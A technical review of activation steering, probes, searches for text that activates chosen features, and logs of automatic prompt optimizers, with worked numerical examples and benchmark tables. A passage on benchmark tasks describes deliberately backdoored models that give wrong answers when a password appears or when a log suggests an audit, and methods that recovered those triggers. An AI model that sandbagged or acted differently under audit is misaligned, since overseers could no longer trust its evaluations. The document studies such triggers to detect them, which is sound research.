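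A linear probe is a simple classifier that reads a concept from an activation. It has a list of weights $w$ and a constant $b$, and it outputs the probability $\sigma(w \cdot h + b)$, where $\sigma(u) = 1/(1+e^{-u})$ is the logistic function. If we steer a layer and apply a probe at that same layer, the output is

$$\sigma\big(w \cdot (h + \alpha v) + b\big) = \sigma\big((w \cdot h + b) + \alpha \, (w \cdot v)\big)$$

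For any one activation, this probability is exactly a logistic function of $\alpha$ with steepness $w \cdot v$. For example, if $w \cdot h + b = -4$ and $w \cdot v = 8$, the probability is 0.018 at strength 0, 0.5 at strength 0.5 and 0.982 at strength 1. The formula also holds if $w$ and $v$ are random vectors, so a perfect fit would not be evidence about the network, which does no computation between the steering and the reading.

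In *Time in the Residual Stream*, Gupta and Shenk (2026) studied how seven models represent time horizons, such as whether a plan concerns this afternoon or the next decade. They increased the steering coefficient from 0 to 1 in ten steps and fitted a two-parameter logistic function to the probability of "long". They did this for every layer of every model and for two kinds of prompt, giving 468 fits. The median $R^2$, the share of the variation that the fit accounts for, was 0.99999. They conclude that the logistic is the correct form.

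A logistic would fit any ordinary S-shaped curve very well. The cumulative normal distribution, for example, never differs from a suitably scaled logistic by more than 0.01, and fitting a logistic to it over its full rise would typically give an $R^2$ above 0.999. But an $R^2$ of 0.99999 implies typical errors of only about 0.001, so it is worth checking whether the probe was applied at the steered layer.

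Gupta and Shenk do not name the readout in the paragraph that reports the fits. Elsewhere in the same appendix, they write that their main steering analysis continues the computation to the end of the network and applies the final layer's probe. They describe the same-layer probe as a separate control and reject it as degenerate, so the fits probably also used the final-layer probe. If so, only the fits for steering at the final layer itself, 14 of the 468, would be logistic by construction. The rest would mean that the layers after the steered one pass the change on almost linearly, at least in the direction the probe reads, which would be a real finding about the models.

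This reading is less certain because the probability of "long" at a coefficient of 0 differed between layers. For prompts that name the time horizon explicitly, the median was 0.064 in the first quarter of the layers and 0.015 in the last. If a coefficient of 0 leaves the activation unchanged, a final-layer probe must give the same value whichever layer is steered, while separate probes at each layer would give different values. But Gupta and Shenk also work with paths between average activations, so a coefficient of 0 might already replace the activation with the average for short horizons. A final-layer probe could then give different values too, so it is unclear which readout these fits used.

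Even a final-layer probe does not measure what the model writes. In a separate experiment, Gupta and Shenk replaced only the component of a short-horizon prompt's activations along the difference of means, using the same component from a long-horizon prompt. They measured the change in the output with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical. The divergence was between about 0.001 and 0.1 in six models. In Llama-3.1-8B it was at most about 0.00000001, and they cannot tell whether this comes from the model or from a fault in the run. They also found almost no overlap between the ten attention heads (components that move information between tokens) that best encoded the time horizon and the ten that most affected the output.

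### How far a first-order prediction goes

A first-order model assumes that the effect of steering is proportional to its strength. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions Within and Across Language Models?*, tested one such model and found correlations of 0.91 to 1.00 between predicted and measured curves. However, those curves run across 14 directions, each compared at the same level of side effects, rather than across steering strengths.

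This family of directions starts at the difference of means. Directions further along correct more for how widely the activations vary within each class, which makes them better probes up to a point. Sadeghi and Becker steered along each direction at six strengths and measured the side effect at each strength as the average KL divergence in next-token predictions on 200 neutral sentences. They then interpolated to find how much each direction changed the target behaviour at one fixed level of side effect.

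The prediction assumes that only the part of the push along the difference of means $\Delta\mu$ has any effect. For a direction $w$ it gives

$$\frac{S(w)}{S(\Delta\mu)} \approx \frac{a_w}{a_{\Delta\mu}} \cos(w, \Delta\mu)$$

where $S$ is the steering effect and $a$ is the strength at which each direction reaches the fixed side effect. A direction with a cosine of 0.25 that can be 1.5 times as strong should have about 0.38 of the effect. In the table, an effect of 1 is as strong as steering along the difference of means.

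| Concept and model | Near the best probe: predicted / measured | Near the difference of means: predicted / measured | Correlation over 14 directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness, Llama | 0.38 / 0.21 | 0.96 / 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Truthfulness, Qwen | 0.33 / 0.25 | 1.11 / 1.12 | 1.00 |
| Truthfulness, Gemma | 0.33 / 0.64 | 0.58 / 1.03 | 0.91 |
| Sentiment, Llama | 0.59 / 0.76 | 1.12 / 1.29 | 0.97 |
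| Sentiment, Qwen | 0.63 / 0.79 | 1.19 / 1.51 | 0.97 |
| Sentiment, Gemma | 0.57 / 1.00 | 0.86 / 1.16 | 0.92 |

The correlations show that the model predicts the shape correctly, but they don't measure errors of scale. For Gemma, the measured effects are often nearly twice the predicted ones. For sentiment in Llama and Qwen, some of the extra effect comes from the part of the push at right angles to the difference of means. The prediction also uses the measured side effects of every direction and the measured effect of one of them, so it can predict relative effects but not a whole sweep without measurements.

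A first-order prediction is a straight line as steering strength increases, so it cannot predict a peak. In the three-token example, the middle token's probability initially rises by 0.104 per unit of strength. At that rate, it would reach 0.43 at strength 3 and 0.74 at strength 6, but the true values are 0.576 and 0.119.

The experiment also shows how much the choice of vector matters, since a direction that is good for detecting a concept may be a poor one for changing it. For truthfulness, the directions that worked best as probes had only 21 to 64 per cent of the steering effect of the difference of means, even though the difference of means was a much worse probe.

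### What a sweep adds to one strong setting

Testing a vector at a single strong setting can show that it has an effect, but not how the effect depends on strength, and this can distort comparisons. Suppose steering at strength $\alpha$ produces an effect of $\sigma(\alpha - 2)$ in a chat and $\sigma(\alpha - 3)$ when the same model works as an agent, so the agent always needs one more unit of strength for the same effect. At strength 2, the effects are 0.50 and 0.27, so steering seems about half as effective in the agent. At strength 5, they are 0.95 and 0.88, which is almost no difference. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026) makes this point about ratios of slopes, which depend on strength and become unreliable near a ceiling. It recommends measuring the horizontal shift between the two curves instead. A full curve also separates potency (how little strength is enough) from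 efficacy (how large the effect can get).

Side effects are another reason to sweep steering strength. Herbster and colleagues tracked honesty or compassion together with coherence, and chose the setting that gave the strongest trait while keeping at least 90 per cent of normal coherence. They compared adding the same vector to every token with two selective methods, which change only the tokens on the wrong side of a threshold. One of these reflects tokens across the threshold, so with a threshold of 2, it moves a token from −1 to 5 along the steering direction and leaves a token at 3 alone. All the methods largely restored the desired trait, but uniform addition damaged general capabilities the most. In conversations of five to ten turns, it also made the model repeat itself much more, which a sweep over single answers would not show.

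Taimeskhanov and colleagues suggest using the curve in a similar way. They would first rule out strengths at which the output collapses onto a few tokens or no longer depends on the prompt. Among the remaining strengths, they would look for the one that expresses the concept most strongly while keeping the rise in cross-entropy acceptable.

Neither procedure shows that the effect is specific to the vector. Testing this requires the random-direction control described earlier for optimization paths, but with equal side effects instead of equal step lengths. Sadeghi and Becker ran this control on factual questions. They steered three models towards "unknown" to see whether the models would say "I don't know" instead of answering wrongly. They called an error uncertain if the model rarely repeated the same wrong answer when asked again, and confident if it usually did.

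| Outcome | Direction | Llama | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertain errors that became "I don't know" (percentage points) | "Unknown" vector | +44 | +30 | +18 |
| | Random | +7 | +9 | +1 |
| Errors that became correct, where the model sometimes knew the answer | "Unknown" vector | 11% | 3% | 3% |
| | Random | 6% | 6% | 9% |

Steering with the vector clearly produces more admissions of ignorance than steering in a random direction, but it isn't clear that it helps the models find correct answers. The random direction did about as well at that, and each of those percentages is based on only 33 to 71 questions. Without the random control, the 11 per cent in Llama might have looked like recovered hidden knowledge.

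The "unknown" vector turned only 2 to 5 per cent of confident errors into admissions of ignorance, a far smaller share than for uncertain errors. But when the researchers increased the strength of the random direction, it also affected uncertain errors far more than confident ones. Steering in almost any direction seems to change uncertain answers, and the "unknown" vector differs in producing more admissions at the same level of side effect. Sadeghi and Becker made the comparison in the table at one level of side effect. Repeating it at every strength would show the range over which a vector works better than a random direction.

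### Steering along a curve

A straight path between two typical activations can pass through activations that never occur in normal use. Suppose all natural activations for some concept lie on a circle of radius 1. The straight line between two points 120 degrees apart crosses the inside of the circle, where there are no natural activations, and comes within 0.5 of the centre. The path along the circle between the same points is about 21 per cent longer.

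*Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) compares three routes between two activations. The first is a straight line, and the second follows a curve through naturally occurring activations. The third, called pullback steering, is built from the outputs so that the model's output distributions change in a natural sequence. The paper reports that the second and third routes approximately coincide. Their agreement is better evidence about the model than the shape of either curve alone, because the second route comes from activations and the third from outputs.

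*PersonaManifold* (2026) describes a similar pattern for personas. For some pairs, the straight path crosses a region without observed personas, and steering to points in that region makes the model incoherent. For other pairs, the straight and curved paths almost coincide in a plot of two principal components, though they may differ in the dimensions the plot omits. The paper recommends using the ratio of curved to straight distance to predict when a curved path will help. *Curveball Steering* (2026) likewise reports the largest benefit where the set of natural activations is most curved, in sweeps on two small models. It evaluates steering with a linear classifier on the last layer's activations, which has the weaknesses of any probe, but also measures the probability of the intended behaviour.

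The time-horizon study gives a different answer. Gupta and Shenk drew a smooth curve through the average activations for ten horizons, from one day to five hundred years. Averaged over each third of the network, the curve was between 3.25 and 6.18 times as long as the straight line between its ends. By the persona paper's criterion, curved steering should have helped. To test this they used a naturalness energy, which *Riemannian-Manifold Steering* (2026) defines as

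$$E(\gamma) = \int_0^1 d\big(\gamma(t), \mathcal{M}_y\big)\, dt$$

Here $\gamma(t)$ is the model's output at point $t$ on the path, $\mathcal{M}_y$ is the curve of natural outputs, and $d$ is the distance between them. Low energy means the outputs stay plausible along the whole path. In 9 of the 14 combinations of model and prompt type, the energies of the straight and curved paths differed by at most 0.0005. The curved path had lower energy in three of the others, and the straight path had slightly lower energy in two. The largest gap, 0.248, was in Gemma2-2B. Gupta and Shenk conclude that straight steering is good enough for time horizons.

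Their measure may make this result almost unavoidable. According to their appendix, the analysis measures the output with a final-layer probe that distinguishes only short from long horizons. The probe outputs a single number between 0 and 1, and a curve of natural outputs from "short" to "long" passes through nearly every value in between. Almost any path would then have an energy close to zero, however strange its activations. Repeating the comparison with the model's full next-token distribution would be a more demanding test.

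## What do searches for text that activates a chosen feature show?

Gradient ascent on an image can change every pixel by a tiny amount. Text doesn't allow this, because a language model takes its tokens from a fixed list, and no token is halfway between "cat" and "dog". The smallest step replaces, inserts or deletes a whole token, so a path through text is a series of prompts, usually one token apart.

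One way around this is to optimize the embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens at the model's input. Embeddings can vary continuously, and the optimizer can replace each one with the nearest real token at the end. However, *Fluent Dreaming for Language Models* (Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar, 2024) points out that the resulting text may activate the unit only weakly. *Bridging Mechanistic Interpretability and Prompt Engineering with Gradient Ascent* (2026) attributes this partly to the mismatch between continuous optimization and discrete tokens. During optimization, the embeddings take values that no text produces, and replacing them with real tokens can lose much of the gain in activation.

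### Greedy coordinate search

Most current methods work with real tokens throughout and use the gradient only to suggest replacements. Suppose the token at position $i$ is $u$, and the optimizer is considering $v$ instead. If $E_u$ and $E_v$ are their embeddings and $g_i$ is the gradient of the unit's activation with respect to the embedding at that position, then the activation should change by about

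$$(E_v - E_u) \cdot g_i$$

One backward pass gives $g_i$ for every position, and so an estimate for every swap. With 12 positions and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 600,000 swaps, far too many to test individually. The optimizer shortlists the tokens with the best estimates at each position, picks some of these swaps at random, runs the model on each resulting prompt, and keeps the prompt with the highest activation. It then repeats with new gradients. This method is called greedy coordinate search, or greedy coordinate gradient (GCG).

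The estimate assumes that the activation is roughly linear over the distance from one token to another. In *ADAPT*, Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026) tested this assumption on recorded searches. The units they studied were latents, which are directions in activation space found by a sparse autoencoder. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites each activation as a combination of a few directions from a large dictionary. Ideally, each direction corresponds to one recognizable feature of the text.

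One experiment on 50 latents in Gemma 2 2B, a small open model, revisited the prompts along the paths of the best and worst of six greedy searches for each latent. It tested 64 new swaps from the gradient's shortlist and 64 swaps that were likely in context according to the language model. High-ranked swaps on the shortlist raised the activation only slightly more often than low-ranked ones, although they accounted for a disproportionate share of the total improvement. Many of the helpful swaps from the language model had poor gradient estimates.

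This evidence comes from intermediate steps, and the final prompts alone could not have provided it. It is mainly about how well the search method works, but it also shows that these latents' responses to token swaps are highly nonlinear.

### A frontier of endpoints

Greedy search tends to produce gibberish, since nothing in the target favours readable text. Thompson and colleagues therefore developed Evolutionary Prompt Optimization (EPO), which maximizes

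$$L_\lambda(t) = f(t) - \lambda \, C(t)$$

Here $f(t)$ is the unit's activation on prompt $t$, and $C(t)$ is the average cross-entropy per token, which is low when a language model finds the text predictable. The weight $\lambda$ sets how heavily the search penalizes unusual text. For example, suppose one prompt has an activation of 8 and a cross-entropy of 9, and another has an activation of 5 and a cross-entropy of 4. The first prompt scores higher at $\lambda = 0.1$ (7.1 to 4.6), but the second scores higher at $\lambda = 1$ (1 to −1).

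The right weight differs from unit to unit, so EPO uses several at once. In the main experiments, on the open model Pythia-12B, it kept eight 12-token prompts, each with its own weight between 0.1 and 10. In each iteration it made 32 altered copies of every prompt, then chose the best of all 256 copies for each weight. The output is a Pareto frontier, the set of prompts for which EPO found no other prompt that was both more fluent and more strongly activating.

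A frontier can look like the history of a search. These are five of the seven prompts on the frontier for one neuron in layer 27:

| Prompt | Activation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| wont get it. I think Jace is the best. | −0.11 | 25 |
| wont get it. I think Jace is the best m | 2.27 | 29 |
| wont get it. I think Jace is the surprise m | 3.02 | 62 |
| wont get taken. I think Jace is the surprise m | 3.30 | 101 |
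| naive poker is. ALL predict JLO being the first m | 4.52 | 1,204 |

Consecutive prompts in the first four rows differ by one token, but the rows are sorted by activation, and EPO may have found the prompts in a different order. The prompts are similar partly because EPO discards all but one every 30 iterations to escape dead ends, and all later prompts derive from the one it keeps.

In the table, replacing the final full stop with "m" raises the activation by 2.38, whereas replacing "best" with "surprise" adds only 0.75. This suggests that the neuron responds mainly to something about the end of the text, perhaps the start of a word beginning with "m". The frontier happens to include the prompts needed for these comparisons, but it omits nearly all the swaps that failed. A run tests 76,800 prompts (256 candidates in each of 300 iterations), while the published frontiers for six neurons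 contain between 4 and 12 prompts each. Storing all 76,800 as token numbers would take less than 4 megabytes.

In one run that Thompson and colleagues show, the frontier advanced throughout, and much of the later progress was among the more fluent prompts. This shows how the scores changed but not which words were responsible.

They also ran EPO 60 times on a neuron in layer 10 that responds to phrases like "for example". The highest activation in each run ranged from 2.4 to 10.2. Above 5, nearly all the prompts contained example-related phrases, including misspellings such as "exmaple" and combinations that would be hard to find in ordinary text. Below 5, many other kinds of prompt activated the neuron. The worst run alone might not have revealed the neuron's main pattern. The best endpoint alone would not have revealed the weaker responses, though a record of the prompts that scored between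 2 and 5 could have shown some of them.

### What rejected swaps can add

The following example, including its activations, is invented. A greedy search starts with a four-word prompt, tries three swaps in the first step and two in the second, and keeps the best swap each time.

| Step | Prompt | Activation | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | the green door opened | 0.2 | |
| 1 | the river door opened | 3.0 | Kept |
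| 1 | the green bank opened | 0.3 | Rejected |
| 1 | the green door sang | 2.8 | Rejected |
| 2 | the river bank opened | 7.0 | Kept |
| 2 | the river door sang | 3.1 | Rejected |

The final prompt, "the river bank opened", activates the unit strongly, but it doesn't show which words matter. In the prompts the search kept, swapping in "river" raised the activation by 2.8, and then swapping in "bank" raised it by another 4.0. These prompts alone are consistent with a unit that responds to "bank" in any context. The first rejected swap rules that out, because "bank" raised the activation by only 0.1 without "river".

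Someone with only the final prompt could also learn this by changing "river" back to "green", so having the optimization history saves little work here. Thompson and colleagues run similar tests on finished prompts. They try 32 replacements at each position, or 384 for a 12-token prompt, and record how far the best and worst replacements lower the activation.

The swaps involving "sang" are more informative. On its own, "sang" raised the activation by 2.6, but it added only 0.1 once "river" was present. This is what would happen if the unit responded to either of two patterns and its activation was roughly the larger of the two responses. Changing "opened" to "sang" in the final prompt would probably have no effect, so tests around the endpoint would miss the second pattern, though a second search from another starting prompt might find it. A fair test of the rejected swaps would compare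 them with extra searches and with swaps around the endpoint, using the same amount of compute for each.

### Two benchmarks that disagree

*ContextBench* (Graham, Stevinson and colleagues, 2025) compared methods on 715 tasks: activating a given latent (205 tasks), rewriting a sentence in a story so that the model predicts a different next word (500 tasks), and finding the hidden trigger of a deliberately altered model (10 tasks). It also tested two variants of EPO. EPO-Assist periodically asks GPT-4o to write new prompts based on the current ones. EPO-Inpainting freezes the tokens that contribute most, along with some random ones, and has another language model fill in the rest.

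The results below are for the latent task and include only text with a cross-entropy between 3 and 9, roughly the range of human writing. They seem to cover only the 102 latents from Gemma 2 2B, since the appendix gives nearly identical win rates for that subset. Activations are scaled so that 1 is the highest in a set of examples from a training corpus.

| Method | Mean activation | Latents on which it beats standard EPO |
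|---|---|---|
| EPO-Inpainting | 3.79 | 60% |
| EPO-Assist | 3.56 | 57% |
| EPO | 3.11 | – |
| Greedy search | 2.11 | 6.3% |
| Corpus examples | 0.85 | 4.1% |
| GPT-4o, given examples and a description | 0.45 | 2.7% |

The advantage of the two variants over EPO is small. For EPO-Inpainting, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the win rate runs from 50.5 to 69.6 per cent. The variants also make the path harder to interpret, because some of its largest jumps reflect the kind of text another language model tends to produce.

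Cardoso and colleagues compared search methods on 486 latents from six layers of Gemma 2 2B. Their method, ADAPT, builds several groups of starting prompts by repeatedly adding likely tokens and keeping the best results. It then combines gradient-guided token swaps with swaps suggested by the language model, and keeps the groups separate so that an early high-scoring prompt does not dominate the search. ADAPT reached a higher activation than greedy search on 70.4 per cent of latents, EPO on 78.6 per cent, and BEAST, which does not use gradients, on 84.0 per cent.

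Greedy search beat EPO on 63.2 per cent of latents in Cardoso and colleagues' comparison, whereas EPO won on 92.4 per cent in ContextBench. The scoring rules probably explain most of the difference. ContextBench excludes text outside the fluency range, which removes most of the greedy search's output. Cardoso and colleagues ignore fluency when scoring and take the best of six independent greedy searches, while much of EPO's search goes towards fluent versions of similar prompts.

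Both rankings use only the final or best prompts. These prompts can still correct a wrong description of a latent. In one case from Graham and colleagues, corpus examples suggested that a latent responded mostly to recent celebrities, but the searches found stronger activations with famous people from the past. Such prompts can also hide shortcuts. In the story task, EPO inserted the target word in 8 of the 20 outputs the researchers inspected. A record of the search would show whether EPO did this immediately or only after more natural changes had stopped helping.

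### Dead ends and starting prompts

Searches that change one token at a time get stuck easily. Thompson and colleagues give the example of an important word made of two tokens. Changing either token alone makes the text much less fluent and may not raise the activation, so the search rejects the change and never reaches the whole word, even though changing both tokens could improve fluency and activation.

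Some of the altered models in ContextBench answer science questions wrongly when a password appears in the prompt. EPO recovered a one-token password in 5.1 per cent of cases and greedy search in 2.5 per cent, but neither recovered any password of two or three tokens. Graham and colleagues explain that there may be no signal until the complete password appears. If so, a full record of the search would be flat and contain no clue to the password.

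A different target can provide that signal. Another model answered wrongly when a system log suggested an audit, and EPO failed to find suitable prompts when its target was the probability of wrong answers. The researchers then trained a linear probe to detect the trigger and used the probe's direction as the target. The resulting prompts produced wrong answers in nearly 100 per cent of cases, though training the probe required examples of the trigger.

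Cardoso and colleagues ran greedy search on 50 mostly difficult latents to measure the effect of the starting prompt. For each latent, three searches started from the same text written by a language model, and three from the same string of random tokens. Among searches that started from the same prompt, the median gap between the highest and lowest final activations was 0.20 times the highest activation in the dataset. Starting from the model-written text did better than starting from random tokens in 62 per cent of comparisons.

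This shows that chance matters even with a fixed start, but it is weak evidence for fluent starts in general. The researchers tested only one prompt of each kind, chosen because they had done best and worst in the main benchmark. The 50 latents came from the same benchmark.

Nando Tezoh, Umar and colleagues (2026), in *BayesPrompt*, found that the starting text had a clearer effect on the wording of the result. They used 371 question-and-answer pairs to search for questions that would lead a small Llama model to give a specified answer. Starting from a fluent question instead of random tokens made the final prompts more fluent for all three optimizers they tested, but it did not make greedy search more likely to produce the answer. A readable final prompt may therefore get its wording from the starting text.

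Their own method is a sampler that proposes random edits and accepts or rejects them according to the joint probability of the question and answer. Once such a sampler has settled, it visits each prompt in proportion to that prompt's probability, so its path, unlike a greedy one, indicates how probable different prompts are. The researchers use the average score at each step to check that the sampler has settled, but keep only the last prompt of each run. The sampler accepts about 2 per cent of proposals, which they take as a sign of a good start, although poor proposals could also explain this rate.

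### A score for the whole path

Cardoso and colleagues also compute one measure from every iterate. They call it hardness:

$$H = \frac{a_{\max}}{\bar{a}}$$

Here $a_{\max}$ is the latent's highest activation in the dataset, and $\bar{a}$ is its average activation over all iterations of all six greedy searches, with negative values counted as zero. Suppose two latents start at zero, then jump to $a_{\max}$ and stay there, one at iteration 5 of 50 and the other at iteration 45. They end at the same activation, but their hardness values are about 1.1 and 8.3, respectively.

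The researchers use hardness only to choose latents for other experiments. They suggest that a latent may be hard to activate if it responds to only one token in the vocabulary, but they don't test whether hardness predicts this. The test would be easy, since they already measure how often each latent is active and how many different tokens activate it. It should control for the final activation, because a search that ends at a low activation will usually have a low average too. It would also need a second search method, since hardness under greedy search may partly reflect poor gradient estimates.

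### Does a higher activation make the text easier to interpret?

Cardoso and colleagues added a penalty for unusual text to greedy search at four strengths, and stronger penalties led to lower activations. This is some evidence against the argument that such a penalty might steer the search away from dead ends. The result does not apply directly to ADAPT, which increases its penalty only late in the search.

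Three raters, one of them an author, then scored prompts for 60 latents to test whether a penalty makes the results easier to interpret. The scale ran from 1 (no visible pattern) to 5 (an obvious pattern that matches the dataset examples). A moderate penalty did not significantly change the ratings, but ADAPT's prompts scored significantly higher than those from greedy search.

For plain greedy search, the correlation between activation and rating was 0.645, so activation accounted for about 42 per cent of the variation in ratings. Prompts whose activation exceeded the dataset maximum nearly always showed a clear pattern, but the relationship was less clear at low activations. The researchers had added ten latents with especially high activations to the sample, which may have strengthened the correlation. The raters also saw an explanation of each latent and its dataset examples, so they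 judged whether a prompt matched a known pattern, not whether they could have discovered the pattern from the prompt.

The correlation is between the endpoints of searches on different latents, so it doesn't show that prompts become easier to interpret as the activation rises within one search. A latent that responds to a common word may be easy both to activate and to recognize. To test whether interpretability improves within a search, raters could score prompts from several stages of each search, in random order and without seeing the activations. If a pattern became visible well before the peak, the later steps might be adding only noise.

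### How models process the results

An image made by feature visualization can strongly activate a unit even though the network processes it differently from a photograph. To see whether something similar happens with text, Melamed, McCabe and Huang studied 17 open models and a small one they trained on children's stories in *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models* (2025). They used a greedy search method from *Prompts have evil twins* (Melamed, McCabe and colleagues, 2023) to find strings that made a model respond much as it did to a natural prompt. Because this method matches a model's output rather than targeting a particular feature, the results may not carry over to EPO or ADAPT.

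The strings used rarer tokens than natural prompts and produced distinctive activations in the models. A simple classifier using only a few numbers from the last token's activation could tell them from natural prompts with high accuracy. The same kind of classifier did little better than chance at telling natural prompts from random ones, so unfamiliar text alone does not explain the difference in activations. Unusual final tokens, such as clusters of punctuation, might explain some of it.

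The researchers then zeroed the numbers that best distinguished the two kinds of prompt. In most layers, this changed the model's predictions by about the same amount for both kinds, so the optimized strings did not seem to depend on a separate mechanism.

They also converted the last token's activation at each layer into a prediction of the next token. In the instruction-tuned models, the predictions for a natural prompt and its optimized counterpart were similar in the early layers, diverged in the middle, and converged sharply in the last few. The agreement at the end is partly due to the method, which selected strings for having similar outputs.

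Other results suggest that models handle these strings partly as they handle ordinary text. *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs* (2025) reports that the middle layers put some scrambled keywords back into their natural order. *Evil twins are not that evil* (Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues, 2024) examines 208 ten-token strings that made Pythia-6.9B produce a chosen continuation. In 73 per cent of the strings, at least one token could be removed without changing the continuation. After this pruning, half of the remaining tokens had 15 or fewer equivalent replacements, but the average was 303 because some tokens had little effect on the continuation. The last token was almost impossible to replace. Natural prompts showed the same general pattern.

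The length of a search path is a misleading measure of progress, because a search can swap one filler token for another many times without really changing what drives the feature's response. A path of 50 swaps may show no more progress than a path of five. It would be better to count only the swaps that change the activation by more than a set amount.

All of this work on internal processing examines finished strings. If researchers recorded the searches, they could run the step-by-step comparison suggested earlier for images, using natural text that contains the feature in place of photographs.

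## What do the traces of automatic prompt improvement show?

A search for feature-activating text scores each prompt by the activation of one latent. Most prompt optimizers instead score prompts by task performance, such as the share of questions a language model answers correctly, and have a language model write the revisions. Their traces often include a written reason for each revision, but those reasons may not identify what helps the model.

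### One round and its log

The solving model answers the questions, and the rewriting model revises the prompt. They can be the same model, but *How to Auto-optimize Prompts for Domain Tasks?* (2025) notes that the model giving feedback is typically the stronger one.

TextGrad, a software package, treats written feedback as a substitute for a gradient. Melcer, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization*, describe a round of this kind:

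1. The solving model answers a small batch of questions with the current prompt.
2. The program puts each answer next to the correct one.
3. The rewriting model explains how the answers should change, and then how the prompt should change to produce such answers.
4. The rewriting model uses this explanation to write a new prompt.
5. The new prompt replaces the old one, in some versions only if it scores higher on a validation set.

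GEPA, whose rounds the opening section described, also learns from written feedback, but it keeps a pool of prompts that do best on different tasks. MIPROv2, an optimizer in the DSPy framework, first writes a varied set of instructions and collects examples that the solving model got right, as Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez and colleagues (2026) explain in *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess*. MIPROv2 then tests combinations of instructions and examples, using the scores so far to choose the next combination. Two neighbouring prompts in its log may therefore be separate drafts rather than a draft and its revision.

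A good log includes the score on every item as well as the prompts and average scores. The optimizer in *Simplicity is Enough* (2026) saves all three each round. It is also useful to log the written feedback, the parent of each prompt, and the rejected candidates.

*Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026) reports a GEPA trace for an agent with two prompts, one for a researcher and one for an orchestrator. Over 240 trial runs, GEPA produced seven candidates, and the validation score rose from 0.672 to 0.874. The trace shows that the first gain came from changing the researcher prompt and the two largest from changing the orchestrator prompt, which readers could not learn from the final score alone. But the validation set had only 24 tasks, and on 500 new tasks the gain was 0.079 instead of 0.202, so the validation scores in the trace overstated the improvement.

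### Which edits go with gains?

Gong and Wen (2026) studied individual steps of prompt optimization in *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't*. They collected 2,095 pairs of consecutive prompts from MIPROv2 for their main analysis and 17,708 from TextGrad and GEPA for a replication. The pairs cover five models and eleven benchmarks, grouped into commonsense, mathematical, logical, sequential and multi-hop reasoning (combining several facts to answer a question). For each pair, the gain is the accuracy of the second prompt minus that of the first on the same questions.

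GPT-4o scored every prompt from 1 to 10 on twelve features, including clarity, redundant content and encouragement to monitor one's own reasoning. For each feature, Gong and Wen compared pairs where the score rose with pairs where it didn't.

Comparing the average gains with and without an edit could mislead, because optimizers make different edits to different prompts. Suppose that short prompts gain 6 points at the next step and long ones gain 1 point, whatever the edit. The optimizer adds a checklist to 80 of 100 short prompts and 20 of 100 long ones. The average gain is then 5 points with a checklist and 2 without, even though the checklist has no effect.

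Gong and Wen correct for this with weights. A statistical model estimates the probability $e$ that the feature would rise, given the earlier prompt's length, number of examples and room for improvement, along with the solving model, dataset, framework and step number. If $\bar{p}$ is the overall share of pairs in which the feature rose, the weights are

$$\frac{\bar{p}}{e} \ \text{if it rose}, \qquad \frac{1-\bar{p}}{1-e} \ \text{if it did not}$$

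In the checklist example, $\bar{p}$ is 0.5. Each short prompt that got a checklist has a weight of 0.5/0.8, or 0.625, and each long one has 0.5/0.2, or 2.5. The 80 short prompts and the 20 long ones now each have a total weight of 50, and their weighted average gain is 3.5 points. The prompts without a checklist also average 3.5, so the false effect disappears. In the real data, weighting changed the estimates by 1.8 points on average.

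Twelve features and five groups of tasks gave 60 tests. Eleven had a p-value below 0.05, where chance alone would produce about three. Two survived a correction for multiple testing:

- More redundant content went with a loss of 6.0 points on sequential tasks.
- More encouragement to self-monitor went with a gain of 6.2 points on sequential tasks.

Both results come from a single benchmark, last_letters, in which the model joins the last letters of several words.

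A separate analysis of inserted phrases found two more results that remained significant after correction. Inserting general instructions such as "make sure to" was associated with a loss of 10.3 points in mathematics, and inserting requests to be brief or simple was associated with a loss of 8.3 points in logic. The logic result was similar in both datasets. The mathematics result came mostly from MultiArith, where the unweighted difference was −27.7 points over 64 insertions, compared with −1.9 points over 14 insertions on GSM8K.

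Gong and Wen make broader claims in the abstract, where they link complexity and general instructions to worse results in mathematics and multi-hop reasoning, and state that step-by-step and self-monitoring edits "improve logical and sequential reasoning tasks". But no result for multi-hop reasoning, added complexity in mathematics or step-by-step edits remained significant after correction. The word "improve" also suggests a causal effect, which they disclaim in the body of the paper.

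The effects Gong and Wen report are only partly robust across different ways of describing an edit, although their abstract calls them robust. They use word count as a stand-in for redundant content and list the two as agreeing, but on sequential tasks a higher word count was associated with a gain of 9.7 points and more redundant content with a loss. The self-monitoring result is more robust. Words related to reasoning were associated with a gain of 6.4 points on sequential tasks in the main data and 3.9 in the replication. But the replication did not repeat the full weighting procedure, so it only checks the direction of the effects.

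### Edits made together, and edits made after failures

Weighting cannot separate the effects of edits made in the same revision. Phrases about reasoning and general instructions both appeared in 24 per cent of the pairs. If a revision adds a worked example, a warning and a new answer format, and the score rises by 5 points, any one of these edits could have caused the gain, or the gain could require two of them together.

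Weighting also can't adjust for things the researchers did not measure. A rewriting model may add "make sure to show your work" because it has just read several failed answers. The instruction then appears most often on runs that were already going badly, and may seem harmful even if it does nothing. An edit can also seem helpful when it does nothing, because a prompt that scored poorly through bad luck will usually score better next time. Gong and Wen name as likely confounders the history of the search and the tendency of successful prompts to accumulate features in later steps.

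A small experiment by Gong and Wen shows that an intervention can give a very different result from a pattern in the logs. In the logs, inserted phrases about reasoning were associated with a loss of 4.8 points in mathematics, which was not significant after correction. When Gong and Wen added structured step-by-step instructions to a prompt for a small Qwen model, its accuracy on 25 GSM8K questions rose from 28 to 60 per cent. The two results are compatible because the new instructions also included a marker for the final answer, and the prompts in the logs already averaged 97 per cent in mathematics, which left little room for any edit to help.

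### Nine answers better, eight worse

Editing a prompt can change many answers while barely changing the average score. Suppose a model answers 35 of 50 questions correctly with the original prompt. After a revision, 9 of the 15 wrong answers become right and 8 of the 35 right answers become wrong, so the new total is 36. Although 17 outcomes changed, accuracy rises only from 70 to 72 per cent, the same as if the revision had corrected one answer and changed no others.

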